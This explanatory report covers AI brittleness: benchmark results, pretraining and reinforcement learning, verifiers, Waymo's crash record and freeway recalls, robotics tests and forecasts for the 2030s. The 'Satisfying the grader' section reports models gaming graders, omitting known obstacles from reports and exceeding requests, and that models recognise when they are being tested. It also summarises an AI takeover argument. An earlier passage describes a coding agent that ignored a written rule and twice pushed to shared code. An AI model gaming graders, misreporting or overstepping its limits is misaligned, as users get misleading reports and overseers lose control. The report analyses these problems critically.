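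Businesses don't always want the model with the best score, either. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, although it scored about half as much on the index as Fable 5.2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. The paper also objects to choosing the fields to test from a standard list of occupations, as Agents' Last Exam does, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. It argues for testing fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, where a better model is worth a lot of money.

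The index can also understate how useful AI is. A draft that a designer could finish in an hour scores zero, the same as an empty file. The agent also can't ask its client for feedback, although Fable 5.2 fixed most of Mollick's complaints within minutes of hearing them. Mollick suspects that with a few hours of human work a week, he could make a real attempt at the business Fable planned. A company can get a lot of value from an agent without letting it finish a project alone.

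## What makes AI systems less brittle

Developers can make an AI system less brittle by changing how they train it. Users can help by giving it more time to reason, connecting it to tools that catch mistakes, or not using it for cases it handles badly. The largest gains so far have come on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

### Broader training and larger models

Developers call the text-prediction stage of a language model's training pretraining. The model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. More varied text leaves fewer cases outside the training data, and a larger network can store finer patterns. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, on N tokens that they kept out of training:

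L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(i)

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score 0.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on some of the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47. These modest improvements came with large changes in capability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing, and the model at 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. General-purpose models are also starting to control robots. OpenAI admits that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

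Broad knowledge can also mislead a model. In spring 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of reasoning, studied 160 runs in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played unfamiliar computer games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models kept mistaking new games for Tetris, Pong and other classics. GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

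### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. The tasks must be ones a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. After learning in pretraining what people tend to write next, the model learns from this practice which steps lead to a correct result.

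Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the training that follows, which makes it possible to estimate that training's effect. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Some of the advantage of o1 and o3 came from reasoning at length before answering, which reinforcement learning had taught them to do well.

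Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI capability and found that three began rising faster at about the time developers adopted reasoning models. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, continued on its old trend. In WeirdML, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that progress on it didn't speed up because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, the models improved most at the kinds of work they were trained on.

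### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are meant to test models on tasks they cannot have practised. In the first two versions, each puzzle has a different hidden rule, such as "keep only the largest shape". The solver has to work out the rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle the organisers kept for ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

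Results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are evidence against the view that AI can only repeat what it has seen. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4 per cent in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent in November at $0.50 a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest for small systems that run without an internet connection rose from 24.03 per cent to 91.25 per cent.

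A new puzzle in a known format is only partly unfamiliar. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny network trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76 per cent of the original ARC puzzles but about 17 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. Its designers had fitted it closely to one kind of puzzle, and much of its skill did not carry over to the harder set.

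ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, is harder because it replaces the grids with small games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People could solve all 135 games, and every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring exaggerated the gap. A level earns

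(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1 per cent for a level it has solved. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players.

By November 2026 the games were no longer hard for the best models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one that preserves its reasoning between moves. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 and 100 per cent, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi. When GPT-6 Astra kept its reasoning and thought for as long as possible, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems.

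High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar situations. Anthropic developed Opus 5, an earlier record holder, after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous best but improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. When a Witness game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of ordinary life lacks.

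### More computation at the time of answering

A user can improve a model's answers without retraining it by letting it reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and goes back when something doesn't fit. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this can matter, and when it stops mattering:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
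|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. More reasoning usually helped, although a little did worse than none, and maximum effort cost the least, probably because the model wasted fewer moves. Once the model could keep its earlier reasoning, extra effort made almost no difference. A similar change raised the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of what looked like poor reasoning was therefore forgetting, which is much easier for engineers to fix.

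Scores typically level off as models reason for longer, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Longer reasoning also can't supply a fact the model has no way to find. Because each extra step costs money, METR has proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which paying the agent and paying people would achieve equal progress.

The best ARC-AGI-2 score more than doubled in a year while the price per puzzle fell by about three quarters. These results support the view in Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, though some sceptics suspect that recent progress mostly reflects higher spending on each answer.

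### Tools and outside checks

Tools such as calculators, databases and code interpreters make AI systems less brittle by moving part of the work to ordinary programs, which behave the same way every time. A model can make mistakes when it does arithmetic without a calculator, but with one it gets the sum right if it enters the right numbers. Some tools also check the model's work.

In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code as it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict where patrols would go. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. If a patrol turned up somewhere other than predicted, that was evidence that the model had misunderstood the rules, an error it might have missed by only rereading its notes.

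Proof checkers are the strictest tools of this kind. A mathematician or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that people have used Claude to write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, for the proof checker Lean.

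A formal proof checker makes long proofs feasible for a model that makes occasional mistakes. It rejects a faulty step at once, however often the model fails and however persuasive the bad argument is, and the model can repair that step without changing the rest. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, but that is far less work than reading the whole proof.

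Most outside checks are weaker. Unit tests, for example, run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, so they miss any fault that no test covers. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests, according to a March 2026 finding included in METR's *Notes*.

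### A second agent as critic

When no program can check an agent's work, a company can have another model check it. This critic lists the draft's faults, and the first agent revises. The critic hasn't already settled on a wrong idea, as the first agent may have, and spotting a mistake is often easier than avoiding one.

There is little evidence that having one model check another's work makes AI systems less brittle. Mowshowitz collected users' opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. One user called it an excellent reviewer of code written by other companies' models, and another said it consistently fixed problems that Opus 5.5 had introduced. These are impressions, and neither includes a comparison with a single model given the same extra time.

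AI critics share many of the blind spots of the models they criticise, and managing them creates extra work. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Theo Browne, who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to make a new level for a video game. It organised its helper agents well, but after two hours it stopped to ask him which of two obscure file names one of its reviewers should use, which he had no way of knowing.

### Limiting the conditions of use

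The oldest way to make an AI system less brittle is to restrict its inputs without changing the model. Suppose a model reads 99 per cent of invoices correctly when the layout is familiar and 60 per cent when it is not. Out of 1,000 invoices, 100 of them with unfamiliar layouts, it will misread about 49. If a clerk processes those 100 by hand, the model will misread about 9. To do this, the company needs a way to recognise unfamiliar layouts, and MYCIN never had a way to recognise unfamiliar patients.

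Operators can limit an agent's actions as well as its inputs, but a written instruction is a weak limit. *Same Song, New Ticker* describes how the programmer behind techtrenches kept a file of rules for coding agents. One agent ignored a rule in capital letters and twice sent its changes to the shared copy of the code. A small program that blocks the command would have stopped it both times. Such blocks work well against actions that somebody anticipated. They also make the system less general, so a business that relies on them gets dependable AI in a narrow domain and still needs people for everything outside it.

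### Why checkable work improves fastest

A reliable check helps at every stage. Developers can use it to score millions of practice attempts, an agent can use it to find its mistakes, and a user can use it to reject bad work. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5 per cent of its attempts. In 50 independent attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution, and a perfect checker would identify any that are correct. Without a checker, the user would have little idea which of the 50 answers to believe.

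The quality of the check matters more as the task gets harder. If a fraction p of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / [p + (1 − p)f]

If a checker accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, 95 per cent of the answers it accepts are right when the model succeeds half the time. That share falls to 51 per cent when the model succeeds one time in 20, and to 17 per cent when it succeeds one time in 100. Making more attempts produces more accepted answers but doesn't raise the share that are right. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, so mathematicians can use a model that is usually wrong.

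Nobody has an exact checker for a request like "make our website feel friendlier". The client may not know what they mean until they see a draft that gets it wrong, and two sensible clients could disagree. Developers have to score the work using human ratings or a model's opinion, and some bad work passes either way. Models can also be unreliable on tasks with exact answers. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts.

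Benchmarks hide some of this difference because, as Naam points out, test designers favour tasks a computer can mark. Their results therefore reflect clear-cut tasks more than the less well-defined work of an ordinary job. Developers know about the problem. The chapter list for *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher on thetranscriptdesk, includes a move from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility".

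### Satisfying the grader

Training on scores may replace one kind of brittleness with another. The pneumonia detector in the earlier example learned to rely on a mark in the corner of the X-ray because the mark predicted the diagnosis in its training data. A model trained on a grader's scores can learn to rely on the grader's habits in the same way. Nobody will notice as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, but when the two differ, the model will do what would have scored well.

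Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He finds it good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, and says it often takes on more than anyone asked for. At Every, a 30-person company that tests new models on its own work, nobody who tried it switched to it. Staff thought its writing had got worse and that it stopped too soon when building software. In OpenAI's own tests, which Mowshowitz quotes, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Leaving out an obstacle may please a grader who sees only the report, but the user finds out about it later.

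Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made a much darker version of this argument in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure than at getting what they want. He also argued that training might produce systems that behave well only because it gains them influence, and that such systems could eventually take control from people. The reviews of Astra are some evidence that models learn to please graders, but they aren't evidence about a takeover, which would also require models to act against people on a large scale and succeed.

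The reviews are also one-sided in places. Several people who gave Astra hard mathematics or science loved it, and one said it finished a project that had taken two months with another model. Astra scored 37.6 per cent on one part of GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, against a previous best of 9.3, largely because it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. The problem also need not grow with capability, judging by Kaplan's figures. Anthropic's models improved with size on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes such scores harder to trust.

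Training on scores can teach a system to satisfy the grader without doing what the user wanted, especially when the task is vague. This is a weak reason to avoid such training altogether, because a proof that satisfies a proof checker is also what the mathematician wanted. Better graders would help, as would users who can reject the work. Larger pretrained models might also help, if they can keep improving.

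### Whether pretraining will keep improving

The 2026 AI100 panel thinks that adding data and computing power is close to its limits, and recent history offers some support for this view. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing in 2025. OpenAI then stopped making each main model about a hundred times larger than the last. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. AI improved enormously over that period, but nearly all of OpenAI's improvement came after pretraining.

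Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same data as confirmation that pretraining still works.

OpenAI expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, while at the old rate it would take almost three years. Whether the new rate is likely to last depends on what caused the acceleration. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make the acceleration a one-time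 catch-up. OpenAI's explanation is compatible with this, since it mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller contribution from AI. Averaged over the roughly four years since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by about 0.06 a year, and at that rate it would reach 0.70 in a year.

The measurements have problems too. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI used only a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the measurements weren't corrected for this change, it could have hidden some earlier progress and made the acceleration look sharper. But the change could not have caused a fall that began in 2026.

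Anthropic's data make a pure artefact less likely. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and is considerably more capable than Fable 5.2. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared between companies.

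Rising cost may be less of a barrier than the AI100 panel's figures suggest. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each to train, according to one of its founders. Transformer estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ for pretraining alone if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern of growth. Better methods, which the panel expected to be the source of progress, have evidently replaced some of the computing power.

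Gains over the next year look likely because both companies already have better models than they have released. The case for several more years at the 2026 rate is much weaker. It rests on a few months of data and on OpenAI's hope that AI will speed up pretraining research as it has sped up mathematics. The loss curve may not show whether that rate has held. Part of any text is unpredictable, though nobody knows how much, so the curve will flatten as models approach that limit. But OpenAI expects each small improvement near the limit to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

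## Self-driving cars and robots

Self-driving cars are the longest-running attempt to turn a brittle AI system into a public service. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and spun it off as Waymo in 2017, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to a company figure in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo limited where and when its cars would drive and gradually loosened those limits, instead of waiting until it had a car that could drive anywhere.

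### A smaller version of the problem

Engineers call such limits an operational design domain, meaning the places, kinds of road, speeds and weather in which a system may drive without a person. Nobody can list everything a car might meet on the world's roads, but a company can first map every street in a few hundred square miles of one city and then test its cars there until surprises become rare. Keeping the cars within these limits keeps driving conditions close to those in training, but it doesn't make the software more robust. For example, the five areas in Waymo's safety statistics get almost no snow, so the statistics don't show how well the cars would handle it.

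Remote human agents help with some of the situations that self-driving cars still can't handle alone. When a car can't interpret something, it can ask an agent for information about the scene. Waymo says these agents are part of the reason it can grow.

Waymo expands its service area in stages. It began expanding south from San Francisco in August 2024, reached Mountain View in June 2025 and announced service into San Jose that November. It opened freeways to selected riders first. One of them, quoted in FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, said the car kept mostly to the right-hand lanes and never went over 65 miles an hour. Waymo can also shrink the area. After its cars drove into flooded roads in 2026, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a notice from the National Highway Traffic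 Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

Restricting self-driving cars to a mapped area can keep them away from snow and unfamiliar towns, but they can still encounter roadworks, floods and police officers inside it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists cars that passed stopped school buses, shut down in a power cut and held up traffic during Fourth of July fireworks.

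### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to the company, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95 per cent lower.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but the crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The method has also passed peer review, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

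The human figure takes several steps to construct:

1. Waymo starts with police records of crashes and estimates of total miles driven in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two cars, each with its own miles.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes, since NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of them never reach the police.
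4. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, which tend to be crowded and to have more crashes.

The third step favours Waymo, but the result doesn't depend on it. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. For crashes that set off an airbag, the reduction was 82 per cent without any correction.

The San Francisco area accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but about 59 per cent of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. Waymo's own crash rates are similar there and in Los Angeles, but human drivers have an estimated 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. An error in the San Francisco estimate for human drivers would therefore change the total considerably. The reduction in Los Angeles was still 65 per cent.

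The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. The comparison therefore shows that Waymo's cars do better than the drivers now on those streets, which is easier than doing better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. It also doesn't show who caused the crashes. Understanding AI looked at Waymo's 45 most serious crashes over several months up to 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was due to a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

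Crash statistics don't count other problems, such as driverless taxis repeatedly blocking fire engines and ambulances in San Francisco. They also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

### Closed lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

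Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause suggests that a car could detect a closure and still drive into it. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled all 3,871 that could drive there, which meant updating their software. The update improved their recognition of roadworks, made them slow down when they detected possible roadworks, and gave remote agents more scope to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

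The same kind of failure recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes, and three more followed on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. On 5 November three taxis entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101. The next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic during debris removal, and several officers had to block it with their cars.

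California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. City rides continued. Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

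On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls. The one for closed lanes had no repair yet, so the interim remedy was to stay off freeways. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had obeyed an officer, briefly lost sight of the officer, and then been in a collision. A person would normally remember that the officer was there. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this by 6 November, but an earlier repair gives reason for caution. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations that NHTSA is now investigating happened after that repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

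### A good average and a bad exception

Waymo's defenders cite the 82 per cent figure, and its critics cite the cones. Both are right, and the arithmetic shows that the two points are easily compatible.

Suppose Waymo's cars handle one mile in 10,000 badly, or 100 miles in every million, because the situation is rare in their training data. On city streets, the cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. To lose that advantage, they would have to have an injury crash about once every 32 miles in those rare situations, which is roughly 8,000 times the average human rate. A car could therefore be far more dangerous than a person in rare situations and still be much safer overall.

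Waymo's injury figures don't include close calls, such as the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November, in which nobody was hurt. But a driverless car moving at freeway speed among people on foot could kill several at once. Because the cars share software, their mistakes come in groups, as on the day in May when seven cars drove into closed lanes.

The number of failures can also rise while the cars improve. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, although its crashes per mile were falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

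The average is the right figure for deciding whether to allow taxis on city streets, where it strongly favours them, but it helps little in deciding whether to add a new kind of road. California's decision fits this distinction, since the DMV barred the taxis from freeways but not from city streets. The bar does harm if it sends passengers to human drivers who crash more often than the taxis, but nobody yet has the freeway data to say whether they do.

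### Robots in factories and simulations

Most robots in industry avoid surprises more strictly than any taxi. They follow a script or a person controls them remotely, according to Epoch AI. The newer systems use AI models that look at a scene and choose the next movement. Their main results as of November 2026 come from very different settings:

| Test | Setting | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
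| Mercedes-Benz trial | Two working factories, one task | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | 96% success |
| AA-Robotics-Sim | Simulated humanoid, ten tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 of 100 attempts |
| RoboLab-120 | Simulated handling of objects | GPT-6 Astra | 74.8% success |
| RoboDojo | 42 simulated tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Briefly ranked first |

Google DeepMind ran the Mercedes-Benz trial with the robot maker Apptronik, on production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a humanoid robot taking metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and setting them on trays in the order each car needed. This is the best evidence of the four that a robot can do useful work, because it was tested in real factories. But a 96 per cent success rate may not be enough. If it applies to each bracket and a tray holds ten, about a third of the trays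 will contain a mistake unless a person or the robot corrects it. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4 per cent to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy on a few tasks and the ability to do many.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gave nine general language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task before being tested in rooms with different layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra did very well at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, working at a conveyor and walking through a warehouse. It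 succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts overall. If it succeeded in all 40 attempts at those four tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

The models mostly had trouble controlling the robot's hands. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between the robot's palms, without ever closing the fingers. In a separate trial with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke the dish at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

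RoboDojo shows another way that averages can mislead. Some of its tasks need precise movement, such as putting tubes into a rack, and others need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number. GPT-6 Astra did badly on the precision tasks and very well on the knowledge tasks, and it briefly led the table because there were enough knowledge tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that a couple more precision tasks might have put another model first.

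A simulation also contains only what its designers thought to include. Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk on almost every surface it tried, but the robot failed on a very rough carpet. Fetch Robotics assumed in its warehouse simulation that people would always go to the nearest robot. They didn't, and this badly affected the software's performance. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of place. A controlled site such as the Mercedes-Benz line has real friction and wear, but the same brackets arrive every day and children don't walk in unexpectedly.

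### Whether physical work will lag by decades

The 2026 AI100 panel said AI won't be able to do plumbing for the foreseeable future, and there are good reasons to expect physical work to change slowly. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable store of recorded movements for robots. A roboticist told Scientific American that someone typically has to guide a robot through a new task hundreds of times to teach it. What one robot learns is also hard to transfer to a robot with a different body, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Physical mistakes, such as breaking a dish, also can't be undone.

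Large models are slow as well. When GPT-6 Astra chose each movement directly in RoboLab-120, it took about 18.6 seconds per decision, according to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026). That delay is acceptable when picking up a dirty plate but too long for catching a falling one. The version that scored 74.8 per cent cost about $36 for each success.

Recent evidence suggests a shorter delay, and the evidence on what robots can learn is stronger than most roboticists expected. GPT-6 Astra had no training on robot data for that test, yet it beat the best specialised model on the leaderboard, which scored 51 per cent. The case for a long delay had rested partly on the idea that robots need their own kind of AI, built from scarce robot data. If general models also work for robots, robotics benefits from all the money and research that go into those models. OpenAI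 has acted on this by merging its separate robotics team into its other work.

Progress has also been fast. On the simulated humanoid, where unfinished tasks earn partial credit, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, scored 71.0. Claude Fable's score rose from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. Some of the slowness is easy to fix. In an experiment with real robot arms, better control software cut the typical time to stand three bottles upright from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost from $164 to $13, without changing the AI model.

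Other limits have changed less. In July 2026 Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly and did much better when they supervised a pre-trained controller. GPT-6 Astra can now specify exactly where a robot arm's gripper should go, but in the humanoid test a separate program still handled balance. Researchers in Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* disagree about whether one large model will eventually do everything. Even if one can, a robot will probably need a small onboard model for when the connection drops.

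An estimate of "decades" therefore looks too pessimistic for factories and warehouses. These are enclosed spaces that an employer can arrange around the robot, and dropping a bracket usually delays work by only a few seconds. Robots can start work there with a reliability that would be unacceptable in a self-driving taxi.

The record of self-driving cars is a better guide to how robots will spread in other people's homes. Waymo's project took about 11 years to reach a public driverless service in one part of Phoenix and another six to reach half a million rides a week, and its cars still can't reliably handle a line of traffic cones. General models should help robots reach a first public service sooner, but they will help less with expanding it, because a company has to find the rare failures one house at a time. A home robot could start with a short list of rooms and chores, much as Waymo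 started with a limited area, but judging by the November results, that list could not yet include the laundry or the dishes.

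## How current forecasts for the 2030s are made

Forecasters make the best-known predictions for the 2030s by asking experts, extending a measured trend, or modeling what happens when AI speeds up its own development. Their dates for AI that can replace people range from 2027 to 2116, depending on the method and on exactly what they predict. These forecasts don't rest on Waymo's history, which is another guide to how long AI takes to get from a working prototype to wide use.

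### Asking experts

A survey combines many people's judgements into a probability or a median date. It can cover questions that nobody has data on yet, such as how many Americans will be working in 2050. The answers depend on who replies and how researchers word the questions.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

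- Slow progress: AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- Rapid progress: AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can run a robot in any home or factory in the world.

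An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so a brittle system that succeeds only occasionally would not qualify. The system did not have to be in use.

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. The superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving slow progress 45 per cent and rapid progress 13 per cent. Every group, including the AI specialists, thought rapid progress was the least likely.

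The economists' median forecast was close to recent growth: 2.5 per cent a year in the United States up to 2030 and again in the late 2040s, compared with 2.4 per cent over the past five years. Many expected long delays before capable AI affected output. If AI progress was rapid, they expected growth of 3.3 per cent a year up to 2030 and 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s, while the AI specialists expected 3.7 per cent and 5.3 per cent for the same periods.

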